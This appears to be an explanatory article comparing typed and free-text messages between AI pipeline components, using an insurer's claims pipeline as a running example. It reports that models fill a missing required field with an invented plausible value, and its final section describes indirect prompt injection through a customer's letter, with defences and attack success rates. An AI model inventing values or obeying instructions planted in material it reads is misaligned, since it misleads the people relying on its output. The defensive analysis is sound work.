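# Typed or Free-Text Messages Between AI Components: What Machines Can Check and What People Can Read

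## What are the two kinds of interface, and what is claimed for each?

An AI pipeline is a computer system that divides a task among several components and passes the work from one to the next. A component can be a call to a language model, an agent (a language model that chooses its own next steps and can operate other software), or an ordinary program such as a database search. A message is whatever one component hands to the next. *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)* (2026) describes PitchCraft, a small commercial pipeline that writes business proposals. One agent reads a meeting transcript and looks up background on the web. Another takes the findings, calls a statistical pricing model and drafts the proposal.

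The builders of such a system must choose an interface, the agreed form of the messages between two components. Messages can be typed, meaning records with named fields that a program can check, or free text, meaning ordinary prose with no required fields. The choice has drawn interest beyond programmers because the messages are often the most informative thing an outsider can inspect, since the inside of a language model is a very long list of numbers that researchers can interpret only in part.

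One claim is that free text makes a pipeline more legible, because any developer or auditor can open the record and read it. A competing claim is that structure makes a pipeline analyzable, because a program can reliably answer questions only about messages whose form it knows.

### One letter, two messages

Suppose an insurer runs a pipeline of three components. An intake component reads a customer's letter and sends a message to an assessor. The assessor decides what the insurer owes and sends a message to a payments component, which transfers the money. A customer writes that a burst pipe has ruined a kitchen floor and encloses an invoice, but the page with the total is missing. The intake component, a language model, gives a total of 1,800 anyway.

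Here is its message in typed form:

```
category: water
amount: 1800
documents_complete: no
```

And here in free text:

> The customer is claiming for water damage to a kitchen floor after a pipe burst. The invoice is missing a page. The amount, 1,800, is a guess.

The typed version follows a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message must have and the values each may take. Here, category must be fire, theft or water, amount must be a whole number from 0 to 5,000, and documents_complete must be yes or no. A validator is a program that checks a message against the schema and any further rules, then accepts or rejects it. It would reject "flood" as a category, "about 1,800" as an amount, or a message with no amount.

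Constrained decoding prevents a language model from writing a malformed message, whereas a validator catches one after it has been written. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break the required format, and the model chooses from the rest. If the format allows only fire, theft or water after "category:", the model cannot write "flood" there, however probable it was.

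Neither method has any bearing on truth. If the intake component files a stolen bicycle under fire, the message fits the schema perfectly and the validator lets it through. That is a semantic error: a message of the right form that is false or wrong for the task. (In a small pilot that Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, ran on one model, schemas reduced badly formed tool calls but not wrong-headed ones.)

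The last basic term is the trace, the stored record of one run's messages, model calls, tool calls and results, in order. If somebody asks why the payments component sent money, they usually have to rely on the trace for the answer.

The two versions of the intake message help with different jobs:

| What someone wants to do | Typed message | Free-text message |
|---|---|---|
| Check that there is an amount between 0 and 5,000 | One comparison by a program | A program must first find the amount in the prose |
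| Send every claim with incomplete papers to a clerk | One rule on documents_complete | A person or another model must interpret the wording |
| Count last year's water claims | A simple query | Hard: "burst pipe", "leak" and "flooded cellar" all count |
| Find out what is missing from the papers | Lost | Stated: a page of the invoice |
| Know how firm the amount is | Lost: a guess looks like a copied figure | Stated: a guess |
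| Report something nobody foresaw | No field for it | One more sentence |

A better schema could keep the information lost in the typed column, with one field for missing items and another that marks the amount as an estimate. But somebody has to foresee the need for those fields, and each one widens the interface, meaning that it permits more distinct messages. The three-field schema is narrow, with only 30,006 possible messages (3 categories × 5,001 amounts × 2 answers). There is no comparable figure for the free-text version.

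The table doesn't show that free text allows the intake component to mention the guess but doesn't require it to. If the model wrote only "water damage, 1,800", the message would be equally acceptable, and a reader would not know about the doubt. The schema at least requires an answer about the documents every time.

### Mixtures

Whether to type a message and whether to check it are separate decisions. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compares several ways of passing a user's requirements between components of one pipeline. In one arm, the orchestrator, the component that hands out the work, writes plain text that states every mandatory requirement and preference. In another, it fills in a record in JSON, a common notation for named fields, listing each requirement with an identifier, a text and the settings it mentions. Neither arm checks the final decision. Another arm adds a check, in which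 a language model compares the record with the proposed decision and passes or flags it. A flag triggers one round of repair, and a second flag makes the system abstain. Even in the JSON arms, the requirement itself is stored as text.

Most real interfaces combine typed fields with free text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, offers a minimal schema for messages between agents. It has fields for the sender, the receiver, the time and the kind of message, which must be one of eight values such as request, propose, reject and failure. Another field, called content, holds natural language. A validator can confirm that an agent sent a rejection and to whom, but all it can confirm about the content field is that it contains text.

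*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source standards for connecting agents to other systems. It found that every agent-to-agent protocol in the sample carries both structured data and conversation. Two of the nine standards carry only structured data, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. Putting a formal frame around a message's content is older than language models. In the early 1990s, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language gave software agents a set of labelled operations such as "ask" and "tell". Messages in its successor, the Agent Communication Language, had formal fields, including sender, receiver and content. The component receiving a message can now also interpret prose in it.

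### Clear channels and typed contracts

The safety interest in interfaces between AI components goes back largely to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much writing on advanced AI had pictured a single powerful agent with its own goals. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some would build new services, so the collection as a whole could do whatever a general agent could do.

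In the report, Drexler discusses interfaces in fairly general terms. He borrows from software engineering the view that functions and interfaces define a system's architecture, and says that splitting large functions into smaller ones makes software comprehensible and maintainable. He concedes that deep-learning components may well stay opaque, but says people can decide what information enters each one, monitor what flows between them, and test them separately. He adds that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded". That argument applies equally to messages made of records, prose or strings of numbers. Drexler does not call for typed messages here.

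The closest thing to such a call is in the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Shah writes that services interact "via clearly defined channels of communication", so the system is interpretable even if each service is opaque. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) adds that programmers can trace outputs from one service to the next, find the service that went wrong and shut it down. Lee assumes that a service's output does not flow automatically into the next service, so that someone can verify it first. PitchCraft does not obviously meet that condition, because it runs its two agents in sequence as a single workflow, and the insurer's pipeline described above does not meet it.

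A channel can be clearly defined and still carry free text, for example if the intake component can write only to the assessor and the system stores every word. Drexler's later essay *Role Architectures* (2023), written after language models had arrived, leaves the format open. It asks researchers to concentrate on what a system "reads, writes, or communicates" and names natural language as one option for keeping that interpretable. It also mentions a more ambitious option, neural representations that people could take apart and explain. A footnote adds that interfaces to specialist tools need not use natural language.

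Shah also doubts that this kind of structure will last. He thinks deep learning has shown that a system trained end to end usually outperforms one assembled from designed parts, and he expects a single general agent to do better than the services at most tasks once someone can build one. If he is right, using channels that people can inspect will reduce performance, and builders will be tempted to do without them.

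The demand for typed messages comes from engineers, who mostly want reliability. Gwen Davis, who writes about developer tools for the code-hosting company GitHub, blames most failures of multi-agent systems on missing structure, not on weak models. Agents exchange "messy language or inconsistent JSON", field names drift, and one agent closes an issue that another has just opened. With a schema at every boundary, an invalid message fails at once and the developer can retry, repair or escalate. Instead of having to "inspect logs and guess", the developer can see which schema a message violated. Davis would also limit what an agent may decide, in one example to four actions: request more information, assign the issue, close it as a duplicate, or do nothing. Davis's post draws on GitHub's experience with its own products and gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what engineers believe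 than of how much schemas help.

*Machine Learning as a Tool* uses the common engineering term "contracts" for typed interfaces. The research agent's output schema guarantees that every field the drafting agent needs is present and of the right type. The guarantee covers only presence and type, so it would hold even if every field contained an error.

Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich (2025), who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, make this camp's fullest argument against prose in *From Black Box to Data Contract*. They argue that software cannot tell from an agent's prose whether the agent is able to continue. For example, "I think this might need escalation" comes from an agent that is stuck, "I'd suggest considering escalation" is an optional suggestion, and "I've completed this, should I escalate?" means that the work is done. Many systems ask another language model to decide which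 is meant, and that model's mistakes add to the original uncertainty. The intake message has the same problem. "The amount is a guess" might mean that the assessor should stop, look at the photographs, or continue but treat the amount with caution.

Their remedy, a protocol called UpFormat, gives every message a state field with a short list of values, one of which calls for a human decision. Ordinary code, not the model, sets the state. If the model reports a confidence below 0.5, the code sends the case to a person, even if the model has indicated that it can proceed. When a message fails validation, the model must either fix it or explain why a human should step in. The proposal is sensible, but they have not yet measured whether it works. The threshold can also route the same prompt differently from run to run, although they say it keeps routing consistent. In their own example, a prompt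 may yield a confidence of 0.45 in one run and 0.52 in another, so the rule could send the case to a person only the first time. UpFormat also keeps a field for a natural-language explanation, so it still uses some free text.

### Prose that anyone can read

Fewer authors argue for free text between components, perhaps because language models produce it unless constrained to do otherwise. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that most current systems use natural language as the default medium between agents, and that builders value it because people can read it, debug with it and step in when something goes wrong.

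Zhou and colleagues describe that case in order to argue against it. They argue that a model's internal state is a point in a space of very many dimensions, while a sentence is a short string drawn from a finite vocabulary. Many different states therefore produce the same sentence, so the receiving agent cannot recover the original state, and the error grows with each exchange. This argument is theoretical, and it does not establish that the lost information matters for a given task. All communication loses something, and the intake schema, with its 30,006 possible messages, loses much more than a paragraph does. The insurer's payments component plainly does not need the intake model's whole internal state.

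The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) defend readable text more strongly in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent, in their sense, calls a language model repeatedly and stores its goals in a "human-readable format". Because it makes and revises plans in light of those goals, people can predict its behaviour much as they predict one another's, from beliefs and desires. The paper concerns the text that one agent keeps for itself, not messages between components, so it supports the claim for prose only by extension. The argument also depends on the stored text actually governing what the agent does.

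### Three readers

Advocates of typed messages and of free text can both promise transparency because they have different readers in mind. Rajagopal and colleagues call prose between agents opaque, which it is for the software that must route the next step. Zhou and colleagues describe human builders who find the same prose easy to interpret.

A record is legible if a person who reads it can correctly say what happened and why. A fluent paragraph can leave its reader confident but wrong, and only experiments on people can show how often this happens. A record is analyzable if a program can reliably answer stated questions about it. A language model can search ten thousand prose messages for signs of doubt about an amount, but it will make some errors.

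Readers of a pipeline's record also differ in how much they know about the system. A developer built or maintains it, knows what each field means, and can run the pipeline again to see whether a fault returns. An auditor comes from outside the team, often long after the event, and may have only the trace. The developer may find "documents_complete: no" clear, but the auditor cannot tell from it whether the customer forgot a page or the insurer's scanner dropped one.

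The program is the most thorough of the three readers and the least flexible. It can check every message the insurer has ever stored in the same way, but it answers only the questions that somebody has written down for it. With typed traces, it can count exactly how many claims the insurer paid last month on documents that the intake component recorded as incomplete, whether or not those records were right. If someone wants to know why this customer received 1,800 on an invoice with no total, the typed trace contains only the number. The free-text trace contains the reason if the intake component happened to write it down.

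## What can a program check in a typed message, and what escapes it?

A validator checks a message in steps, and the later steps need more knowledge than the earlier ones. Suppose the insurer adds two optional fields to the intake message, one for the customer's policy number and one for a clerk's approval code. The validator can then run five checks before the assessor sees anything:

| Check | A message that fails | What the validator needs |
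|---|---|---|
| Does it parse, meaning that a program can split it into named fields and values? | "water 1800 no", without field names | The notation |
| Are the required fields there, and no unknown ones? | No amount, or an extra field called urgency | The schema |
| Is each value allowed? | A category of "flood", or an amount of 9,000 | The schema |
| Do the fields agree with each other? | An amount of 3,000 and no approval code, if the insurer wants one above 2,000 | A schema with conditional rules, or ordinary code |
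| Do the fields agree with outside records? | The number of a policy that lapsed last year | A lookup in the insurer's database |

Parsing is the easiest check, but a parser can be too strict. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of agents that operate other programs through their windows and buttons, describes an assistant that crashes if the model writes "x=331 y=79" without a comma. The task fails even though the screen position is clear.

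*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the errors models make in tool calls, the typed messages a model uses to operate a program, by where software can catch them. With only the list of tools and their schemas, a validator can reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a call with an invented or missing field, or a call that gives "lots" for a numeric amount. A well-formed call to a real tool can still be wrong if the agent isn't allowed to use that tool yet. To catch that error, the validator also needs information about the task's progress.

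The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol accepts schemas with conditional rules, which can check that fields agree with each other. Before that, builders often had to put such rules in a tool's written description, where a model might not follow them, or in the program behind the tool. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, demonstrates the rules on a fictitious bank. A transfer above 10,000 dollars must include a compliance code, and a transfer within the bank cannot carry the fields of an international one. JSON Schema, the notation for these rules, still can't add numbers. If the intake message listed separate costs for the pipe, the floor and the labour, the insurer would need a few lines of ordinary code to check that they add up to the amount.

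No schema can tell whether a policy exists, because a schema describes only the message. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* found that 33% of the applications it studied lacked checks that the target of an action was ready. One program, for instance, tries to use a virtual machine that hasn't finished starting. Caldeira's compliance code has a similar weakness. The schema only compares the code with a fixed placeholder that anyone can read in the schema, so a matching code doesn't prove that anybody approved the transfer. Caldeira acknowledges this and says that a real bank would have to verify the approval on its own server.

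### What the sender gets back

When the validator rejects a message, the customer's request is still unresolved, so the sender needs to try again. Whether the retry succeeds depends partly on the error message. Caldeira sent the same faulty transfer, 12,500 dollars with no compliance code, to two versions of the bank's tool. The older version returned "transfer rejected", which could equally mean a missing field or an empty account. The newer one returned "'compliance_approval_code' is a required property". The model then copied the code from the user's instructions, and the second attempt went through.

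This is more a demonstration than a test. Caldeira withheld the code from the first attempt, since a capable model would often have included it, and wrote the surrounding software so that only the detailed kind of error led to a retry. Still, it seems right to distinguish errors the sender can repair, such as a missing field, from those that a retry won't fix, such as a payment from an empty account. The error should make clear which kind it is. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a similar validator that reports missing fields, wrong types, disallowed values and dropped fields, and permits a limited number of repairs. It also stops faulty calls before they run, because their error output would otherwise clutter the text that the model reads next.

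*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) measures how different error messages affect a model's ability to fix its plans. In each of 50 generated text adventure games, a model wrote a short plan of commands and a validator ran it. If a command was impossible, the model got an error and could try again, up to four attempts in all. In one game the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The plainest error reported only that command 1 was not admissible. Other versions added where the plan failed and which command caused it, and the fullest also listed up to 12 commands that were possible at that point. The model received the fullest version either as prose or as a record with named fields.

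| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion parameters) | Games won, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same plus possible commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same plus possible commands, in named fields | 36 | 29 |

The list of possible commands accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and it worked as well in prose as in named fields, though the named fields saved a few attempts. In a subset of 15 games, the plain, vague error led to no more wins with eight attempts than with four.

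The list also made the game easier by turning an open question into a choice among at most 12 commands. The same approach would suit some of the insurer's fields. An intake component that has written "flood" is unlikely to choose wrongly once it reads that the category must be fire, theft or water.

The amount field is more troublesome. If the model writes "about 1,800", the validator will reject it and report that the field takes a whole number. The obvious fix is to write 1800, which removes the only sign that the figure was a guess. If the model leaves the amount out, the validator will report a missing field, and the model can pass the check by making up a number. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports a 2024 finding that when a request lacks a required value, models usually invent a plausible one instead of asking for it.

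Sometimes the schema leads models to send wrong values. *SPRING-5* (2026) examined 121 test requests that neither of its two models could answer correctly from the tools' original descriptions. In 50 of them, the description called for a special value, such as "dontcare", in a field whose type couldn't hold it. When the field accepted only whole numbers, the models made up a year or sent 0, when they should have left the field out. In four other requests, the schema ruled out the correct value.

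The insurer's schema has the same fault. It requires an amount for every claim and doesn't allow "unknown", so when the page with the total is missing, the check rejects a message that leaves the amount out but accepts a guess. Allowing "unknown" would fix this problem, but the insurer would have to notice it first.

### Water, 1800, complete

Now suppose the intake component makes one more mistake and overlooks the missing page:

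```
category: water
amount: 1800
documents_complete: yes
```

This message parses, has all its fields, and contains only allowed values. Its amount is below the limit for an approval code. With a valid policy number added, it would also pass the lookup. The insurer would then pay 1,800 on an invoice with no total, even though every check in the table had worked as designed.

To catch the error, a person or a program has to compare the message with the customer's letter. The insurer could add a rule, for example that the scanner's page count must match the "page 1 of 2" printed on the invoice. That rule would catch this error but not an invoice from the wrong plumber.

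Models often enter wrong values that still fit the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the resulting record with the correct one. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, and it got every value right in 48.6% of the records. In one example, the transcript of a meeting about a new product gave the target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model entered "25 to 35". A validator would accept that value, and a person who hadn't read the transcript would see nothing odd in it.

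These figures probably overstate the problem. The scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong where the answer key has "American", and a correct list in a different order loses points. One example schema in the paper includes a free-text field for reasoning, which a model is unlikely to match word for word. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7%. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and stronger models have come out since. (They work for a company whose own model is among the 21, though it didn't come first.) Even so, correcting for these problems probably wouldn't close a gap of 17 points.

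Constrained decoding does little to correct wrong values. When Singh and colleagues had the model providers enforce the schema for three models on 115 meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports much the same for tool calls. A Llama model and a Mistral model already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. A third model, Qwen3-8B, gained 15.5 points in validity and 5.5 in accuracy, presumably because constrained decoding fixed the form of some calls that were otherwise correct.

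Most of the remaining errors are in content. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios for agents from their tools' specifications, attributed 223 faulty tool calls to wrong values, 35 to wrong format and 31 to wrong type. A schema validator could catch most of the format and type errors, but it could catch a wrong value only if the schema forbids it.

### The same rules as prose and as a schema

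Sigdel and Baral's pilot tested whether it helps to give a model the schema itself, and not just a description of the rules. Earlier comparisons were confounded because a schema usually contains more information than the prose it replaces. Sigdel and Baral therefore wrote one contract for each tool, listing its fields, types, limits and examples, and generated both versions from it. They tested three conditions: prose descriptions, schemas, and schemas with detailed error reports that identify the faulty field. The tools, the tasks and the rest of the agent stayed the same.

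The agent had to diagnose faults in a small simulated software system by searching logs, reading configuration files and running tests. There were eight tasks, and the agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. Sigdel and Baral counted a call as malformed if it broke the contract. To count semantic errors, they listed the sequences of calls that could reasonably solve each task, and counted any well-formed call that fitted none of them.

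| Mean per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Semantic errors | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas cut malformed calls by almost a third, while semantic errors more than tripled. Only a well-formed call can count as a semantic error, so when a schema turns a malformed call into a well-formed but useless one, the call moves from the first category to the second. The increase therefore doesn't show that schemas make models choose worse actions. The two categories together came to 6.32 errors per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, so the agent failed about as often either way.

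The pilot is also very weak evidence about any model a company would use. Sigdel and Baral ran a single model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and it solved no task in any condition. They removed random variation from the model's output, so the three repetitions of each run may add little. A model this small may be unable to use an error report. Detailed errors made no difference to either count, to two decimal places, whereas Ray and Goyal's much larger models improved a great deal once their errors listed what was allowed. Sigdel and Baral are careful to call the study a pilot throughout. Its main value is the method, which someone could repeat with a model that can do the tasks.

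### Messages that depended on belief

Builders of software agents had to consider what typed messages meant in the 1990s, before language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, labelled each message with the speech act it performed, such as telling, asking or proposing. FIPA's standard has 22 of these acts. A program could easily check the label, but the designers also wanted it to have an exact meaning, which they defined by what the sender believed and intended.

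Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* gives precise definitions for KQML, whose lack of them had been a long-standing complaint. An agent may "tell" another something only if it believes the content and knows that the other wants to know it. After a successful "tell", the receiver knows that the sender believes the content. For the similar "inform", FIPA (2002) specifies that the sender believes the content, intends the receiver to believe it too, and doesn't think the receiver already knows it.

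Under FIPA's standard, an "inform" message saying that it is raining entitles the receiver to believe only that the sender thinks it is raining and wants the receiver to think so too. Whether the receiver should also believe that it is raining depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. FIPA recognises that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but leaves those cases out of the standard's scope. Every agent must also support a reply called "not-understood", an early version of the validator's error report. The reply includes a reason, although FIPA admits that the agent receiving the reason may not understand it either.

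In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge calls checking the form of messages "of course trivial". To check their meaning under these definitions, you would have to establish that the sender really believes what it asserts, and nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of belief to an arbitrary program. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) gives the example of an old program inside a wrapper that sends KQML messages for it. There is no precise definition of when the old program believes something, so nobody can prove whether its messages are sincere.

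Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, made a similar objection at about the same time. Singh argued that a standard is useful only if people can test whether an agent complies with it, which they can't do if messages are defined by private beliefs. Singh wanted to define messages by the public commitments they create. A winning bidder at an auction owes the money whatever they were thinking, and anybody in the room can see whether they pay. Similarly, an agent that quotes a price would have to honour it for a stated period, and people could identify a breach from the record of messages alone.

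Wooldridge's remedy kept the idea of knowledge but defined it by the program's internal state. On this definition, a program knows that a pipe has burst if it could be in its present state only when a pipe has burst. Somebody who has the program can then, in principle, prove whether its messages are sincere. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, requires that "an independent observer" be able to determine whether an agent complies. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) notes that several agent programming languages instead adopted the message types and ignored their official meaning.

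This objection doesn't affect documents_complete, which describes the customer's papers. A clerk can open the envelope and find out whether the value is wrong, whatever the intake component's internal state was. But if the insurer adds a field called confidence, with the values low, medium and high, and the schema doesn't define them further, the objection applies in full. The validator will reject "fairly" and accept "high", but "high" seems to describe how sure the component is. If anything, the objection is harder to meet now, because Wooldridge's method needs a program whose possible states somebody can reason about, and that isn't realistic for a large language model. UpFormat, the protocol from Upwork, has the same problem, because its rule for sending cases to a person relies on the model's self-reported confidence.

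The insurer can largely avoid this problem by defining the field differently. It could specify that "high" means the amount appears word for word in the scanned documents. A program could then search the scans for 1,800, fail to find it because the page is missing, and stop the payment. The insurer would no longer need the model's opinion, since the program could fill in the field itself. Alternatively, the insurer could follow Singh's approach and attach a consequence to the word, so that "high" releases the money without a clerk and any loss counts against the team that runs the intake component. An auditor could check from the trace whether the insurer had followed that rule.

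The insurer can also keep "high" as a report of confidence and test it by comparing it with results over many claims. If clerks reopen 100 claims marked "high" and find the right amount in 94, the insurer learns roughly how often amounts marked "high" are right. The check applies to the whole batch, though, so an auditor who has only the trace of the kitchen-floor claim can't tell whether it is one of the 94 or one of the 6.

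## What can be guaranteed about a whole pipeline if its messages are narrow?

A validator checks one message at a time, when a component sends it. If the messages are narrow, a builder can also establish facts about every possible run of the pipeline, including runs nobody has tried. A program can confirm in advance that the components fit together. The builder can calculate the maximum amount of information one component can pass to another, and can prevent instructions hidden in a customer's letter from reaching the component that spends the money. Each of these guarantees has conditions, and some are easy to miss.

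### Do the parts fit?

Suppose the insurer's intake team adds a fourth category, "storm", without telling the assessor's team. The first storm claim will fail, perhaps weeks later. A program that has both schemas can find the fault on the day of the change by checking that the assessor accepts every message the intake component may send. An intake component that sends amounts up to 5,000 is compatible with an assessor that accepts amounts up to 10,000, but not the other way round. If every connection in the pipeline passes this check, no component will receive a record its schema rejects. The check doesn't require running a model, and the work grows with the number of connections rather than the number of possible runs.

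Programmers call this static type checking. Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, applies it to agents with a small language called plumbing, which is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose. Each connection carries a stream of one kind of value, such as whole numbers, text, or records with named fields. Besides agents, the language has a few standard components that copy a stream, discard it, merge two streams of the same kind, or wait for a value from each of two streams and pass them on as a pair. Before anything runs, a compiler checks that each output matches the input it feeds. A pipeline that passes is itself a component with stated inputs and outputs, so a builder can put it inside a larger pipeline without rechecking its internal connections.

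In Waites's main example, agents write a cover letter. A composer drafts the letter, and a checker returns a record with a true-or-false verdict, a commentary and the draft. Failed drafts go back to the composer with the commentary. Drafts that pass go to a critic, and any that score below 85 also go back. The compiler checks all of this wiring, including both loops. Waites argues for these checks largely because they save money, since a builder who finds a wiring fault during a run has already paid for the model calls.

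The value of the check depends on how narrow the types are, and in this example they are mostly wide. The draft, the commentary and the review are all text fields. The composer's input is also plain text, so the check at that boundary excludes very little. Waites deliberately gives the critic no pipe from the applicant's source materials and describes this separation as "a consequence of the types". That seems too strong. The wiring rules out a direct pipe, but the composer has the materials and could paste a whole CV into the draft, where the critic would read it. The compile-time check also relies on each agent producing the type it declares, which software can only check once the model has written its output.

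Components whose message types match can still get stuck. If the assessor waits for a clerk's approval while the clerk waits for the assessor's recommendation, neither can proceed, a situation programmers call a deadlock. To rule this out, a program must check the order of the messages as well as their types. Waites promises checks for deadlocks only "within limits", and leaves most of the work on protocols to a sequel, *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (2026).

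*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee with a tool called ZipperGen. The builder writes one description of the whole conversation, in which each choice is made by a single participant, and the software derives a separate program for each participant. In the paper's example, a planner decides whether a human reviewer should look at a plan. The plan goes to an executor either way, and an orchestrator combines the executor's result with any critique from the reviewer. The orchestrator has no direct way to tell whether a critique is coming. If it takes whatever arrives first, it may process the result too early and reach a state from which the run can't finish properly. ZipperGen avoids this by having the planner send the orchestrator an extra message that reports the choice.

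Bollig and colleagues prove that a partial run of the derived programs can always continue to a proper end, and that the complete runs, once the extra messages are removed, are exactly those the description allows. They checked the proofs by machine in the Lean proof assistant. Both results hold even if a language model writes the description while the system is running, as long as the description is valid and well typed. The model then doesn't need to know how to write programs that run side by side without blocking each other, which is hard even for people.

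The proofs treat every model call, tool call and human decision as a black box that returns a value of the right type. The pipeline will still stall if a call never returns. It will also run forever if a loop's owner always chooses another round, because the theorem establishes that a run can finish, not that it will. The theorem doesn't cover the quality of the model's answers.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the description is sensible. If the insurer specified that a payment comes after a clerk's approval, the derived programs would preserve that order. But in Bollig and colleagues' example, the executor doesn't wait for the reviewer, so it may carry out a bad plan before anybody reads the critique. They intended this behavior, and ZipperGen preserves it too.

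### How much can a narrow message carry?

The intake schema permits 30,006 messages. Capacity is usually measured as the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is about 14.9 bits. One message can therefore give the assessor no more information than 15 yes-or-no answers could.

We can only estimate how much information prose carries. In 1951 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated from their success that printed English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. At one bit per character, 200 words of English (about 1,100 characters with spaces) carry very roughly 1,100 bits, or 74 times as much as the intake message. A sender that didn't have to write natural English could pass more than 5,000 bits in the same length, because 26 letters and a space allow up to 4.75 bits per character.

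The limit on the typed message is useful because it doesn't depend on the sender. The intake model may be badly trained, or it may be following an instruction hidden in the letter, but the assessor will still receive one of 30,006 messages. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system called FIDES that uses this kind of limit. FIDES ranks types by capacity, from yes-or-no answers to fixed lists of options to free text. Builders can then write rules that treat a value according to how much information it could have carried. For example, a rule might let a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email influence an important action, because the answer carries at most one bit from the email.

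This bound applies to a single message, and the total grows with each message sent. If the assessor can make the intake component retry, 74 messages can carry as much information as the 200-word paragraph. Even one message can hold a four-digit PIN, which takes 13.3 bits. To limit leaks, an insurer therefore has to cap the number of messages per claim as well as their size. It would also have to consider timing, since a component can convey another bit by answering either at once or after a minute. Costa and colleagues' security model excludes timing and anything an observer could infer from which tools an agent calls.

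One open text field removes the ceiling. Suppose the insurer adds a field called notes that accepts any string. The intake component can now copy the whole letter into it, however narrow the other three fields are. Such fields are common, and both Waites's records and UpFormat's messages have them. Limiting the field to 280 characters would restore a ceiling, but a high one, at about 1,330 bits with letters and spaces alone. A number field with no maximum also has no ceiling, because digits can stand for letters. The insurer's cap of 5,000 on the amount field therefore limits how much information the field can carry, as well as how much money the insurer can lose.

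A message's capacity also has little to do with the harm it can cause. If the intake component sent only a yes or no to the question "pay the full 5,000?", the message would carry one bit, about a fifteenth of what it carries now, but a wrong yes would cost 5,000. Limits on the payments component give the insurer a much more useful bound. If that component pays at most 5,000 per claim and 40 claims a day, the insurer can lose at most 200,000 a day, however wrong the intake messages are.

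### Keeping the letter's instructions out

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. If a customer's letter contains an instruction to the insurer's software, the model might therefore obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Training is making models better at resisting it, but can't guarantee that they will.

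Narrow messages allow a different kind of defence. One component reads the letter but has no power to act. It sends only numbers and fixed choices, which can't hold a sentence, to a second component that can act but never reads the letter. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four types of value in these messages: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list that the builder has vetted. It also keeps lists short, so that a sender can't spell out a text in many small pieces. If some free text has to reach the end of the process, it is carried in a sealed variable that the acting component can pass on but can't read.

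They tried the design on three agents. The shopping agent buys a product that matches a user's request, and product reviews are the untrusted text. A separate model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on its relevance. The shopping agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent arranges meetings by email and receives the other person's proposals as a list of one-hour slots.

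The bug-fixing agent was the hardest to design. A model reads the untrusted bug report and passes on a category of bug, a rough size for the repair, and a list of suspicious places, each with a file number and line numbers. A planner that has never seen the report then writes three repair plans in ordinary prose. A judge that has read the report picks one, but may return only the plan's number. The barrier therefore bans prose only from components that have read untrusted text.

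| Agent and model | Tasks done, unprotected | Tasks done, protected | Attacks that worked, unprotected | Attacks that worked, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

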